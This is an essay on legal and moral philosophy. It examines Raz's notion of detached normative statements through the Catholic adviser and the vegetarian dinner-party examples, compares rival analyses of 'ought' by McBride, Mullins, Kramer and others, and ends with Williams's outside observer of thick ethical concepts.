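The legal man also helps with a strange consequence of Kelsen's theory. Kelsen held that nobody can say without contradiction that a law is legally valid but morally invalid. For him, calling a law valid meant that people ought to do what it prescribes, so calling it morally invalid as well meant that they both ought and ought not to do it. He thought a speaker had to choose between the legal and the moral point of view, and quoted the saying that one cannot serve two masters. Hart found this puzzling, since people condemn valid laws all the time. On Raz's account, as Carpentier explains, they do so by combining two kinds of statement. Someone who says "Every man of eighteen must report for service, and every one of them ought to refuse" speaks first as the legal man would and then for herself. She would contradict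 herself only if she said both from the same point of view.

### Did Kelsen mean this?

Scholars dispute whether Kelsen had any such theory. Carpentier names four who doubt Raz's reading, among them Stanley Paulson and Lars Vinx. *Joseph Raz on Kelsen's Basic Norm* denies that there is any justified normativity in Kelsen. It argues that the basic norm accounts only for the unity of a legal order, and that Kelsen's account of legal normativity is purely technical. On that reading, the anarchist professor needs no special way of speaking. She can use the lawyers' "ought" much as a football commentator uses "offside". The example of the Argentine president also supports that reading, because it distinguishes legal from moral obligation, while Raz's Kelsen has only one kind of "ought".

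Another dispute concerns Kelsen's debt to Kant. Paulson (2019), in *The Neo-Kantian Dimension of Kelsen's Legal Theory and its Limits*, argues that Kelsen needed a Kantian argument for his theory because he would not base law on either facts or morality. Such an argument assumes that we have knowledge of the law and works back to what we must presuppose to have it. Paulson thinks that Kelsen's argument fails, but that any account of the theory that omits it is a distortion. *Joseph Raz on Kelsen's Basic Norm* is more critical, saying that Kelsen ignored or misrepresented Kant's most fundamental ideas. Kelsen may not have been much of a Kantian by the end of his life. In *Report of a Visit to Prof HLA Hart in Oxford*, the Swiss legal philosopher Walter Ott records Hart's recollection that Kelsen told him at Berkeley that Hume was the greatest philosopher.

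Finnis raises a different objection, on behalf of natural lawyers. Raz's essay adopted Kelsen's claim that natural lawyers cannot call a law legally valid but morally wrong. Finnis replies that they characteristically do, and that even the book on natural law to which Raz referred his readers reports them doing so. If Finnis is right, natural lawyers, as much as positivists, need a way to state a law they condemn.

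The anarchist is the best evidence for Raz's reading. If Kelsen's "ought" had always been a lawyers' technical term, it is hard to see why he ever thought an anarchist would have trouble using it. But in his footnote Kelsen says only that the professor can describe the law without approving of it, and doesn't explain how. Raz probably credited him with a more developed theory than he had. Either way, the theory has to be judged on its own merits. Raz's best-known example of it does not involve the law of a state.

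### The Catholic adviser

In *The Authority of Law* (1979), Raz imagines a Catholic who is an expert in rabbinical law. An Orthodox Jewish friend who knows less about the subject asks him, "What should I do?" Both understand that the friend wants to know what his own religion requires. The Catholic tells him, though both know that the Catholic does not think rabbinical law binds anyone. Raz had some experience of this position. According to Finnis, he came from an entirely irreligious home in Haifa and seems never to have become religious, yet a school friend remembered his lawyer-like brilliance in Talmudic studies.

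Raz doesn't specify the friend's question. Suppose the friend asks whether he may carry his house keys to the synagogue on the Sabbath. Orthodox law forbids carrying things through the public streets on that day unless a boundary, often just a wire strung between poles, encloses the area. The Catholic knows that a storm brought the wire down overnight, so he tells his friend, "You should leave your keys at home."

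His answer is a detached statement, which is a statement of what ought to be done from a point of view the speaker need not share. A rabbi who gave the same advice in the same words would normally be making a committed statement, because he would endorse the norm behind it. Whether a statement is committed or detached depends on how the speaker uses it on that occasion. The same Catholic makes a committed statement when he tells his son to go to Mass, and a rabbi can make a detached one when he explains to a class what a rival school of interpretation requires.

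Raz denied that the Catholic is talking about what anybody believes. To check the advice, the friend would consult the codes and rulings or look at the wire, not poll Orthodox Jews. The advice is correct even if the whole congregation has missed the storm damage and gone out carrying keys, just as the parking by-law was valid even though no driver had heard of it.

This helps positivists by separating what a legal statement is about from the facts that make it true. They can hold that social facts settle what the law is without agreeing with Austin that legal statements are about those facts. The Catholic, for example, relies on social facts, such as what the codes contain, to reach a conclusion about what his friend should do.

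Raz went further and said that a point of view may have no adherents. On an obscure point, the Catholic may give an opinion that no rabbi has ever held. The Catholic could still say what rabbinical law requires even if it had never had a follower. Lawyers do something similar with draft constitutions for states that never came into being. Someone who studies such a draft can say that the president must resign at seventy, although there was never a president and nobody ever accepted the rule.

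Positivists can therefore allow Hart's teacher of Roman law to state the duties of Roman slaveholders without needing a living Roman to endorse them. But while "The president must resign at seventy" may be true from the draft constitution's point of view, that gives no reason to think the draft was ever law anywhere. To decide that, positivists still need a test of when a legal system exists, such as Kelsen's requirement that it be by and large effective or Hart's that officials accept its rule of recognition.

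### Why the adviser does not say "if"

On Raz's view, the Catholic speaks *on the assumption* that rabbinical law is valid, but the assumption is not part of what he says. Geometry students do something similar when they suppose that two lines meet and then write "so the angles are equal", with no "if" in that line. Raz rejected the proposal that the Catholic's answer is shorthand for the conditional "If rabbinical law is binding, you should leave your keys at home." That proposal would offer a simple explanation of why he can give the answer honestly, since anyone can accept a conditional while rejecting what comes after the "if".

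Grammar gives Raz some support, because detached and committed statements have the same form. Reading detached statements as the simplest kind of conditional also creates a logical problem, because logicians count such a conditional as true whenever the part after "if" is false. If rabbinical law is not binding, then every conditional that begins "If rabbinical law is binding" is true, and the Catholic could not have been wrong even if he had told his friend to take the keys. More sophisticated conditionals avoid this problem. McBride notes that Raz did not offer a detailed analysis of his own, and several philosophers, including McBride, have since argued that detached statements are conditionals after all.

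On Raz's account, an anarchist professor who writes that a court got the widow's tax wrong is contradicting the court about what the widow owes. Because Kelsen's basic norm is only a presupposition, one might instead read legal scholars as saying only what people ought to do if the first constitution is binding. On that reading, a textbook and a court could hardly disagree, since the textbook would say that the widow owes the tax *if* the constitution is binding, the court would say that she does not owe it, and both might be right.

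### One "ought" for law and morals

Hart gave "ought" a separate meaning in law, but Raz held that the word keeps its ordinary meaning and that speakers can use it without its full normative force. When an actor on stage shouts "The house is on fire!", the sentence has its usual meaning, but the audience doesn't act on it. The Catholic adviser likewise uses "should" in its ordinary sense without endorsing what he says, but he expects his listener to act on it.

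Raz insisted on a single meaning because of how people use the words in earnest. Brian Bix's *What Does Law Claim?* sets out the argument. Officials claim a right to impose duties on other people in matters that affect basic aspects of their lives, and Raz thought that such a claim is moral simply because of what it is about. In a 1984 reply to Hart, he added that we may justify our own conduct by self-interest, but can generally justify telling others what to do only by pointing to what they morally ought to do. On this view, a tax inspector who tells a landlord to pay, and means it, is making a moral demand. The anarchist professor uses "ought" with the same meaning as the inspector, but without endorsing the demand.

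The claim about detached speech that most helps Raz's positivism is that people can say "ought" in its ordinary sense without endorsing the law. If this is right, Raz can accept the natural lawyers' view of the word and still hold that a law can exist without merit.

A positivist who thinks that legal "ought" has its own meaning can do without detached statements. Bix explores the idea that legal "oughts", like those of chess and etiquette, have their own kind of normativity and need no translation into moral terms. Carpentier makes a related point about validity. If calling a law valid only means that it belongs to a certain legal system, then anyone can say so without commitment, and we don't need a separate category of detached statements.

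The example of the friend with the keys gives Raz some support. The friend may also have promised to let his sister into the house at noon, and he would then have to weigh what he should do under rabbinical law against what he should do because he promised. He can do this without first translating one "should" into the other. We would expect this if "should" has the same meaning in both cases, but it doesn't prove that it does, because people also weigh what is prudent against what is right, and few would conclude that prudence is a branch of morality.

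Raz's later statements were bolder. Finnis quotes him in 2009 as writing that "legal discourse is moral discourse". Raz explained that even people who think the law is not morally binding use moral terms to discuss it, because they are dealing with powerful institutions that hold its standards to be binding. In his view, with rare exceptions, they have no choice but to address those institutions on the assumption that the standards are binding. This fits a barrister arguing before a court she considers illegitimate. The Catholic is in an easier position, since he could refuse to answer the question or report what rabbis have written.

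### Borrowing from committed speakers

Raz described detached speech as parasitic on committed speech. People could not say what ought to be done from some point of view unless they understood what it is to say, and mean, that something ought to be done. If the members of a community recited what various codes require but never held themselves or anyone else to anything, it is hard to see what they could mean by "ought" beyond "appears in the code".

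Detached speech depends on there being committed speech of some kind, but nobody has to be committed to the particular norm in question. Raz can therefore consistently hold that a point of view may have no adherents. A lawyer who knows from ordinary life what it is to have a duty can work out a president's duties under a constitution that nobody ever adopted. MacCormick's hermeneutic observer, by contrast, needs there to be people who care about the very rule he describes.

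Roger Shiner used the dependence against positivism. He argued in *Norm and Nature* (1992) that a theory of law should reproduce how law functions in the lives of people who take the internal point of view. According to Shiner, this point of view requires commitment to the law's justification, and positivists who describe the law in detached terms cannot capture it. *Shiner on 'Detached Legal Statements'* (1995) defends Raz by distinguishing what a speaker understands from what she endorses. Someone who makes a detached statement must understand how people ordinarily use words like "duty" and be able to see that an action raises moral concerns, but she can do both without endorsing the law she is stating.

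The defence shows that positivists can state the law without being committed to it, but not that they can explain law by detached statements alone. If everyone who spoke of legal duties spoke as the anarchist professor does, they would all be speaking from the point of view of someone who holds people to the law, and nobody would actually hold people to it. Positivists therefore have to say something about what committed people are committed to, which is where natural lawyers wanted the discussion to begin.

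### Hart's concession

Hart came to accept that his division of statements into internal and external was incomplete. He endorsed Raz's category of detached statements in *Essays on Bentham* (1982) and again in the introduction to *Essays in Jurisprudence and Philosophy* (1983). In Hart's original scheme, a driver who, like Holmes's bad man, cares only about avoiding fines could remark on the camera at the lights or report that other people treat red as a reason to stop. With Raz's category added, he can also correctly say "I have a duty to stop here" without accepting the rule.

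Hart may not have understood detached statements as Raz did. In 1983 he explained that he should have distinguished between accepting rules and recognising that other people accept them. But the hermeneutic observer in *The Concept of Law* already recognised that others accept rules. Carpentier concludes that Hart, at least in 1983, mistook detached statements for what Kramer and others call moderate external ones. Raz's speaker not only recognises that others accept a rule but also takes up their point of view, without sharing it, to tell someone what to do. A hermeneutic observer could tell the friend that Orthodox Jews treat carrying keys beyond the boundary as forbidden, but the friend would still have to work out what he should do.

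The difference mattered less to Hart than to Raz, because Hart had already used a separate legal "ought" to explain how a lawyer can avoid moral approval. He also continued to deny that a judge who accepts the law must do so for moral reasons. In *Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability*, Toh sides with Hart on acceptance, against Raz's view that it necessarily amounts to moral endorsement.

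Hart's version can also deal with an obscure point of law on which nobody has an opinion. Hart can say that the adviser recognises which general tests other people accept, such as the authority of certain codes, and applies them to a case those people have not considered. This covers most of what lawyers do for their clients, but not the constitution that nobody ever adopted, because in that case there is no acceptance for the adviser to recognise.

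## The vegetarian's friend: what a detached "should" means

In Raz's other well-known example of detached speech, a meat-eater goes to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend and tells him, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." The speaker doesn't believe that the meat gives her friend a reason not to eat the dish, and according to Raz she isn't saying that it does. She is only telling him what he ought to do from a vegetarian's point of view.

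In one way this case is harder than the Catholic's advice about rabbinical law, because many vegetarians think eating meat is wrong for everybody, Anna included, and not only for vegetarians.

Suppose the dish is a lentil stew, with ham minced so finely that nobody can see it. Clara, another guest and herself a vegetarian, puts the smoky taste down to paprika and tells Ben, "You can eat this." A good analysis of Anna's sentence should then give these results:

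1. "Should" means what it would mean if Clara said the same sentence.
2. Anna and Clara disagree, and Anna is right.
3. The remark helps Ben decide what to eat.
4. Anna can make it honestly while thinking that ham is fine for anyone.

### A missing "if"

Perhaps Anna has left out an "if", and her full remark would be "If you intend to stay vegetarian, you ought not to eat this dish."

McBride objects that this lets an intention create a duty, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Ben does intend to remain a vegetarian, so the conditional implies that he ought, unconditionally, not to eat the stew. By the same reasoning, if anyone who intends to be a serial killer ought to murder several people, a man can acquire a duty to murder just by deciding to become one. The conditional also fails to keep Anna uncommitted. She knows what Ben intends, so she would have to conclude that he ought not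 to eat the stew, but Raz says she doesn't believe this.

Silk (2014), in *Why 'Ought' Detaches*, defends the inference. ("Detaches" here is the logicians' term for drawing the second half of a conditional as a conclusion, and is unrelated to Raz's sense.) Silk argues that the conclusion follows as long as both "oughts" are relative to the same standard. Anna may then conclude that *by vegetarian standards* Ben ought not to eat the stew, which she can accept without qualms. The defence seems right, but it makes the "if" look unnecessary, because an "ought" relative to vegetarian standards keeps Anna uncommitted without a condition about Ben's intentions.

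### An "ought" that governs the whole conditional

McBride keeps the conditional but moves the "ought" to the front: "You ought: if you intend to keep to vegetarianism, not to eat this dish." With I for Ben's intention, E for his eating the stew and O for "ought", the two versions are:

- Plain conditional: I → O(not E)
- Wide-scope conditional: O(I → not E)

Given I, one can derive O(not E) from the plain conditional but not from the wide-scope one. Under the wide-scope version, Ben ought only to avoid intending to keep to vegetarianism while eating the stew. He can do this by leaving the stew or by giving up vegetarianism. Likewise, the serial killer ought to avoid intending to be a serial killer while murdering nobody. But the norm against murder dominates, in McBride's terms, so he ought to drop the intention. If he is a psychopath who can't drop it, he ought to keep it and kill nobody,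 even though this breaks the wide-scope requirement.

McBride writes "if you intend" because he holds that a requirement must be possible to violate. If the condition were "if you are to act as vegetarianism requires", Ben could violate the requirement only by acting as vegetarianism requires and also eating the ham, which is impossible. So McBride bases the requirement on rationality, which requires that a person's attitudes fit together.

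McBride also accepts John Broome's view that how rational people are depends only on their minds, which creates a complication. If a bully forced the stew down Ben's throat, Ben would have eaten it while intending to keep to vegetarianism, yet he would be perfectly rational. McBride therefore starts from a requirement on Ben's intentions alone, that if Ben intends to keep to vegetarianism, he should intend not to eat the stew. McBride then adds that people do what they intend to do if nothing prevents them. He leaves open why anyone ought to be rational in this sense, and reports that Broome finds it plausible that we ought to be but can't find an argument for it.

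The analysis leaves Anna uncommitted and gives Ben some guidance, but the guidance is odd because he could also follow it by renouncing vegetarianism. Someone who warns him off the stew doesn't normally mean to offer that alternative. The analysis handles disagreement less well. McBride accepts that the same sentence expresses different propositions in committed and detached use. When Clara, speaking for herself, says "You can eat this", she denies O(not E). Her denial is consistent with O(I → not E), because the wide-scope version was designed to stop O(not E) from following. On this analysis, Anna's remark doesn't contradict Clara's, although Clara has plainly made a mistake about the stew and Anna has not.

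### "Should" relative to a set of rules

Mullins starts from a theory of words like "ought" and "must" that many linguists and philosophers accept, largely because of work by the linguist Angelika Kratzer. On this theory, "ought" has a single meaning, but the context must supply two things for a sentence containing it to be true or false. The *modal base* is the range of situations that the relevant facts leave open, such as all the ways the evening could go given that there is ham in the stew. The *ordering source* is a standard that ranks those situations. "Ben ought not to eat the stew" is true if he doesn't eat it in any of the top-ranked situations. The sentence is therefore true if we rank the possible evenings by how well they fit vegetarian rules, since he eats no ham in the best of them, but probably false if we rank them by how much protein he gets.

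Mullins illustrates this with games. After four balls, a baseball spectator can say it ought to be a walk, because the batter walks in every situation that best fits the rules. Someone who thinks chess is silly can truly say that you must open with a pawn or a knight.

This explains most of how Anna's statement works. Its truth doesn't depend on her opinion of ham, and she and Clara mean the same thing by "should." If both have vegetarian rules in mind, they disagree about whether Ben eats the stew in the best evenings, and Clara is wrong. Ben already accepts the rules, so a true statement of what they require is enough to guide him.

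The same theory also creates a problem for the wide-scope conditional. Suppose that Ben is badly anaemic and ought, all things considered, to give up vegetarianism. Then in the best situations he does not intend to keep to it. A simple conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so in all those situations it is true that if he intends to keep to vegetarianism, he eats the ham. On this theory, "You ought: if you intend to keep to vegetarianism, to eat the ham" is therefore true. McBride could reply that requirements of rationality follow a different logic, but he would have to supply that logic.

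It is less clear that the theory gives Raz the moral "ought" he wanted in law. According to a Jotwell review of Mullins's later work, the standard theory doesn't commit anyone to reading the legal "ought" as moral. "Legally, J ought to stop at the red light" could mean that the law places J under a moral obligation to stop. But under the theory itself, the sentence means only that J stops in the situations the law ranks highest. The theory can give "ought" the same meaning in law, morals and chess because that meaning includes so little.

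### Why "should" sounds like approval

If "should" is merely relative to rules, we need to explain why people so often hear approval in it. Mullins uses the philosopher Paul Grice's idea of a *conversational implicature*, which is something a speaker communicates without saying it. Suppose someone asks a friend for water, and the friend answers, "I have some orange juice." The friend hasn't said that there is no water but implies it, because a cooperative speaker who had some would have offered it. That implicature depends on the question, but some expressions carry an implicature in almost any context. For example, "Some of the guests are leaving" suggests that not all of them are. Grice called these implicatures generalised, and Mullins argues that "ought", "must" and "obligation" carry a generalised implicature that the speaker endorses the rules in question.

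He traces it to economy. Speakers leave out what listeners will assume anyway, so "he opened the door" suggests that he turned the handle. People who tell others what they must do usually rely on standards they hold themselves. Saying so each time would be tedious, and listeners assume it anyway.

Mullins applies four standard tests for implicature to legal statements, and Anna's sentence passes them too:

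1. *A listener can work it out.* If a stranger told Ben not to eat meat, Ben would take the stranger for a vegetarian, because people rarely give such advice otherwise.
2. *The speaker can cancel it.* "You should not eat this dish, though I see nothing wrong with ham" is not a contradiction.
3. *Rewording does not remove it.* "You mustn't touch that dish" suggests approval of the rule as much as the original does.
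4. *The speaker can add it without redundancy.* "You should not eat this dish, and I think you have good reason not to" sounds normal. "He finished his dinner and he actually ate it all" does not, because finishing a dinner already means eating it all.

Anna doesn't need to cancel the implicature aloud at the table, because Ben knows that she eats meat, and this shared knowledge blocks the inference. Linguists disagree about whether such knowledge cancels the implicature or stops it from arising. Mullins concedes that generalised implicatures may then differ from the orange-juice kind only in degree, but his account of Anna works whichever view is right.

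In the master's thesis *Why There is No Problem of Normative Legal Language* (2023), Landay observes that the hint can also be one of disapproval. A lawyer who says "*Legally*, you're not allowed to do that anymore", stressing the first word, suggests that she dislikes the law, since she could have just said "you're not allowed". Landay thinks this indeterminacy weakens any pragmatic explanation. It does make Mullins's test sentences, most of which begin with "legally", weaker evidence. But Grice's theory predicts that unnecessary words will carry hints of their own, and Raz's sentence has no such qualifier.

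Mullins's account is less convincing about committed vegetarians than about Anna. Suppose Clara tells Anna, "You should not eat that ham," and Anna answers, "That's not true." If Clara's "should" is relative to vegetarian rules, Anna is mistaken, since those rules do forbid ham. Clara would then be making her moral claim only by implication, which is hard to believe when that claim is what they are arguing about. Mullins could say instead that Clara's "should" is relative to whatever standards really ought to govern what people eat. That explains the disagreement, but then Clara and Anna would be saying different things if each told Ben not to eat the stew.

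### Speaking as if one accepted the rules

Another family of theories holds that Anna speaks for the moment as a vegetarian would. Philosophers who follow Hart particularly need such a theory. On Hart's analysis, which Toh defends in *Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability*, acceptance comes with an internal statement and is not just something listeners infer. If that is right, Hart's followers must explain how outsiders can use the same words without that acceptance. The obvious suggestion is that outsiders simulate the acceptance an insider would sincerely express.

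In *Legality* (2011), Shapiro called Raz's account of detached statements "mysterious" because it seemed to require two statements that express the same proposition but are true under different conditions. Kramer, who calls detached statements simulative, replies to Shapiro in *In Defense of Hart*. He removes the mystery by holding that a simulative statement is true under the same conditions as an internal statement in the same words, and that the two differ only in how the speaker uses them.

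Simulation also puts Anna and Clara in direct disagreement, because people can disagree inside a pretence. Readers of Sherlock Holmes argue about whether Dr Watson's war wound was in his shoulder or his leg, since Conan Doyle wrote both, even though they don't believe Watson existed.

But shared truth conditions are less helpful for explaining Anna's statement about the ham than for explaining statements of law. For Kramer, people have a legal duty to do something if not doing it would violate a legal norm. A judge who supports a statute and a lawyer who detests it can agree on whether it would. But Clara's "You should not eat this" seems to be true only if there is really something wrong with Ben's eating meat. If Anna's sentence is true under the same condition, she is telling Ben something she thinks is false. She might reply that she is only simulating and asserts nothing. Yet Ben is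 about to choose his dinner based on what she said, and if the stew turns out to contain no ham, he can fairly complain that she misinformed him.

Anna also probably doesn't need to simulate anything, if that means imagining herself in a vegetarian's place. A waiter can check a chart of ingredients and say "You shouldn't have the stew" without thinking about why anyone would object to it.

In *Mere formalities*, Wodak (2018) compares some norms with fiction for a different purpose. Philosophers often say that etiquette, unlike morality, is "not really normative", and sceptics reply that nobody can explain what "really" adds. According to Wodak, most attempts to explain it assume that morality is like etiquette with something added, and then get stuck trying to say what the addition is. He proposes instead to explain what is missing from etiquette, which he thinks is not really normative in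 roughly the way that Sherlock Holmes is not really a detective.

The question matters for rule-relative accounts of "should", which by themselves give no set of rules more authority than another. Wodak describes a pimp who beat a woman he was fond of because "the rules of the game" demanded it, though he knew it was immoral. He should have beaten her according to those rules, but not according to moral standards. To say that he followed the *wrong* standard, we need to explain why morality has an authority that the pimps' rules lack.

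Fiction is a good model for an outsider who has already decided that a set of rules has no authority. Anna might think this about vegetarianism, but she could also be undecided about eating meat and still warn Ben in the same words. Clara wouldn't see her moral convictions as being like fiction, and Wodak doesn't make that comparison. His theory is about standards like etiquette.

### Describing a point of view

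On a simpler reading, Anna is describing the vegetarian point of view, and her statement is short for "From the vegetarian point of view, you should not eat this dish." Shapiro reads detached legal statements this way in a passage that McBride quotes. On Shapiro's reading, when Holmes's bad man calls a rule valid, he expresses the point of view of those who accept the rule of recognition. His statement is true if judges accept a rule of recognition that validates the rule, whether or not he accepts it himself.

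The reading is close to Raz's own words and leaves Anna entirely uncommitted. It lets "should" keep its moral meaning, since a description of a moral outlook can contain moral words, just as a summary of a novel can contain the word "murderer". It also doesn't turn Anna's remark into a report of what vegetarians believe, since Clara hasn't noticed that her own point of view rules out the stew.

The perspectival reading has more trouble with how people combine detached and committed statements. Suppose Anna tells Ben, "You should not eat anything with gelatine in it." Ben reads the label on the dessert, finds gelatine, and concludes in earnest that he should not eat it. His argument seems complete, but on the perspectival reading it lacks the premise that the vegetarian point of view is correct. Ben believes that premise, so he can still reach his conclusion, but a theory of what Anna said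 ought to explain why nobody would notice the gap. David Enoch, a legal philosopher whom Mullins cites, remarks that detached and committed statements "behave logically as if there were no semantic difference between them".

The reading also omits the aim of guiding the listener, which Carpentier counts as part of detached speech. This objection is weaker, because a description can also guide. A driver who hears that the bridge is down will turn round, even though the speaker has only described the bridge. If Ben is already a vegetarian, a description of what vegetarianism requires may be all the guidance he needs.

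Landay raises a different problem, about Raz's "legal man", who has worked out everything that the law implies. In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Company*, a passenger sued over valuables stolen from his private cabin. Innkeepers were liable for thefts from guests' rooms, but railway owners were not liable for thefts from sleeping berths, and neither statute nor precedent covered steamboats. Landay thinks there was no answer for the legal man to work out, and concludes that the legal man's point of view is inconceivable. This conclusion seems too strong, because Raz accepted that legal systems leave some disputes without a correct answer, and a point of view can be incomplete, as a vegetarian's is if it rules out ham but leaves other foods undecided.

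### Whether there was anything to explain

Luís Duarte d'Almeida argued in 2011 that Raz's notion of a detached statement fails and that the problem it was meant to solve is a false one. The first argument, as Landay reports it, concerns Raz's claim that Anna speaks *on the assumption* that vegetarianism is valid. Either the assumption makes no difference to whether her remark is true, and so is pointless, or it supplies everything the remark says, and the remark is uninformative. It would be uninformative, for example, to tell an Orthodox Jew that, from an Orthodox point of view, he ought to do as the Torah requires. He wants to know what the Torah requires. Nobody believes the answer simply because they are Orthodox, so the adviser need not take up an Orthodox point of view to give it.

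Anna's remark looks especially vulnerable, since "It contains meat" already gives Ben all the information he needs. McBride replies that a plain fact can make a requirement apply. When Ben learns about the ham, he also learns that eating the stew would clash with his intention, and therefore something about what he ought to do. Raz could reply more simply that the first half of the remark can be useful without the second. Makers of traditional Parmesan use rennet from calves' stomachs, and many vegetarians don't know it. If Anna sells cheese for a living and tells Ben that he shouldn't eat the Parmesan, he has learned what to do even if he never asks why.

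Raz could answer the charge that the assumption is pointless by saying that it tells Ben which standard Anna is applying. An anthropologist at the same table would learn the same fact but could only record it, while Ben, who shares the assumption, can act on it. This description is fair, but it concedes much to Duarte d'Almeida, because Ben could do just as much if Anna said "Vegetarianism forbids this dish", which she could say without taking up any special point of view.

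On the second claim, Duarte d'Almeida holds that people commonly use normative words just to state the content of legal materials, and that this raises no puzzle. Like Hart, he thinks these words have different meanings in different settings. Mullins reaches almost the same conclusion from the opposite premise. He thinks "ought" has one meaning everywhere, which never includes endorsement, so using it to describe law is no more mysterious than using it to describe hopscotch. He thinks we still have to explain why listeners presume endorsement, and how a community comes to treat certain practices as giving people reasons.

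Swaminathan objects to Raz's examples. Anna can tell Ben that he should not eat the stew, then add that she is not at all committed to his avoiding it, without puzzling him. By Hare's test, her "should" is therefore not a moral one. Swaminathan concludes that the "oughts" in Raz's examples are either relative to some body of norms or not normative at all.

Raz could answer that Hare's test takes for granted what is in dispute, that a moral "ought" always commits the speaker. The disclaimer sounds natural from Anna but would sound bizarre from Clara, which suggests that what Ben knows about the speaker matters at least as much as the meaning of the word. But Swaminathan has found a real difficulty. If Anna were asserting the sentence and her "should" kept its full moral meaning, we would expect her disclaimer to clash with it however well Ben knew her, just as Moore's sentence about the rain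 sounds absurd even from an old friend. There is no such clash if her "should" is relative to a rule.

Raz's writings leave some room for such an account. Mullins finds passages in which committed and detached speakers "say" different things, but also one in which a person who uses normative terms "normally implies" acceptance of the rules. A defender of Raz who builds on that remark would disagree with Swaminathan mainly about whether rule-relative statements should be called normative.

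The dinner party example has another weakness. Most meat-eaters in Anna's position would think Ben had a reason to leave the stew, because he has resolved not to eat meat and would be upset to learn that he had eaten some. Landay makes a similar point about the Catholic adviser, who may want to spare his friend the worry of having disobeyed the Torah. The adviser is then neither fully committed nor fully detached. Raz stipulates that, in Anna's view, the meat gives Ben no reason at all to refrain. It would be more realistic to say that she rejects the reasons vegetarians give.

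### What depends on the analysis

On all of these accounts, Anna can say she doesn't accept vegetarianism, and her remark still depends on facts about the stew and about what vegetarianism forbids. The remark gives Ben a reason not to eat the stew only if he also has an intention, accepts the rules, or believes that the vegetarian point of view is correct, depending on the account. We don't need to choose among these accounts just to know whether the lawyer in the abortion case can advise her client honestly.

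The choice of account decides whether Anna contradicts Clara, whether Anna's "should" is a moral one, and whether she must take up a vegetarian outlook even briefly. The rule-relative account, with commitment as an implicature, handles Anna's case best because it explains her honesty and her disagreement with Clara without giving "should" a second meaning or requiring her to pretend. It is weakest at explaining what committed vegetarians say to people who don't share their rules, and someone who believes in Raz's moral "ought" could reasonably refuse to give that up.

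The accounts also differ in how much an outsider has to understand. Mullins says that citing the rules of omertà, the Mafia's code of silence, in a detached way requires some understanding of how mafiosi use them in earnest. The waiter with the chart needs to understand very little. But like the clerk with the printed sheet, he won't be able to answer if Ben asks about something that isn't listed, such as oysters, which a few otherwise strict vegetarians eat because they doubt that oysters feel pain.

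## The visitor who learns a community's ethical word: grasp without sharing its values

Thick concepts such as cruelty and chastity often raise the waiter's difficulty with the oysters. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams considered how far an outsider can understand such a concept, and described an observer who comes to understand how a community uses it without adopting it himself.

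Suppose a researcher, Nadia, spends a year at a boarding school where the pupils despise snitching. She thinks their code mostly protects bullies. In her first week she writes down a definition: snitching is telling a member of staff that another pupil has broken a rule. The definition soon fails. A girl runs for the nurse because her drunk roommate won't wake up, and the school suspends the roommate, yet nobody calls the girl a snitch. A boy leaves a rival's cigarettes on a windowsill where the housemaster is sure to find them, and everyone calls him a snitch, although he has told nobody anything. By spring Nadia judges such cases correctly before she hears what the pupils say, and she still thinks the code is bad.

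### What Williams's observer can and cannot do

Williams introduced the observer while arguing against prescriptivism, which he associated with Hare. On this theory, a thick concept is a description with a prescription attached, and the description alone settles where the concept applies. Williams replied that how people "go on" from one application to the next depends on the interest that the concept represents. He says an observer who wants to follow them must therefore "imaginatively" grasp the concept's evaluative point, meaning the interest or value that explains why the community groups certain acts together. The point of "snitching", for example, is roughly that pupils must not turn the staff's power against one another.

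An observer who grasps a community's ethical concept without sharing its values can report and anticipate how the locals use it, and even take part in their discussions about it. Williams also allows him to say that their judgements are true. This needs a defence, because if the observer says that the headman spoke truly when he called a boy F, where F is the local concept, it seems he should be willing to call the boy F himself, and he is not.

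Williams answers with an example from school slang. Suppose only members of a school may call one of its buildings "Weeds". An outsider can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", but he can say that Smith said so and that what Smith said is true. Similarly, the observer can recognise a truth he is not in a position to state in the locals' words.

So the observer may not apply the concept entirely in his own person, and it "may not really be his". He also has no word of his own that picks out exactly the same acts independently of the locals' interest in them. Nadia can talk about "what they call snitching", but that phrase still uses the pupils' word. Williams takes an observer's intelligent use of such phrases as evidence of understanding.

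The slang example is weaker on this point, since an outsider can use the building's ordinary name. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, calls the analogy "infelicitous" for this reason and offers one about time. In 1960 people knew that no one had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but that judgement would be false if we made it now, because our position in time has changed. We can say that no one had walked on the moon before 1969, but what people knew in 1960 involved no reference to 1969. Moore admits that this analogy is also flawed, because we can still form the false judgement that no one has ever walked on the moon, whereas people who have lost a thick concept can apply it only when playing a role.

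Whether the locals' judgements are true depends on how much they imply. Williams imagines a "hypertraditional" society whose members all use the same thick concepts and rarely reflect on them. If their judgements imply that it is right to live by these concepts, an observer who disagrees must call the judgements false. Williams thinks we need not read them this way, because the question of whether to use a concept arises only when somebody reflects on it. On his reading, the members can have ethical knowledge, since they apply their concepts carefully and withdraw a judgement if the facts turn out to be different.

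He admits that the example is artificial. Nadia's pupils argue about their code late into the night, and when one of them says "that was snitching", the pupil may well mean that nobody anywhere should do such a thing. Nadia can then agree that the act falls under their concept, but not that everything the pupil said was true.

### McDowell on going on to new cases

Williams took the case against prescriptivism largely from John McDowell, who made it in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) and in a 1981 paper. *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, by Croom, is about the 1981 paper. McDowell was arguing against the view that competence with a thick concept divides into sensitivity to some neutral feature of the world and an attitude towards whatever has that feature. Croom quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of an imaginary tribe, the Kumi, who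 have a concept *gopa*. The Kumi see that someone has killed an outsider in the face of danger, conclude that the act was *gopa*, and then glory in it.

The argument against this division has five steps:

1. If competence divides in this way, the neutral feature alone settles which acts the word covers.
2. Someone could then learn which acts it covers, new ones included, without trying to understand why insiders admire or despise them.
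3. But the acts may have nothing in common that anyone could see without seeing the evaluative point.
4. If so, a person blind to the point would have nothing to guide her when a new case came up.
5. For any concept like this, then, the division fails.

The argument depends most on its third step, which Croom supports with the concept of courage. Describing courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict is too broad, because the description also fits a man who wants to read in peace in a hospital and slaps every crying baby in the room, which is not courageous. We could add that the determination must be of an appropriate kind, but then we would need to evaluate acts to apply the description.

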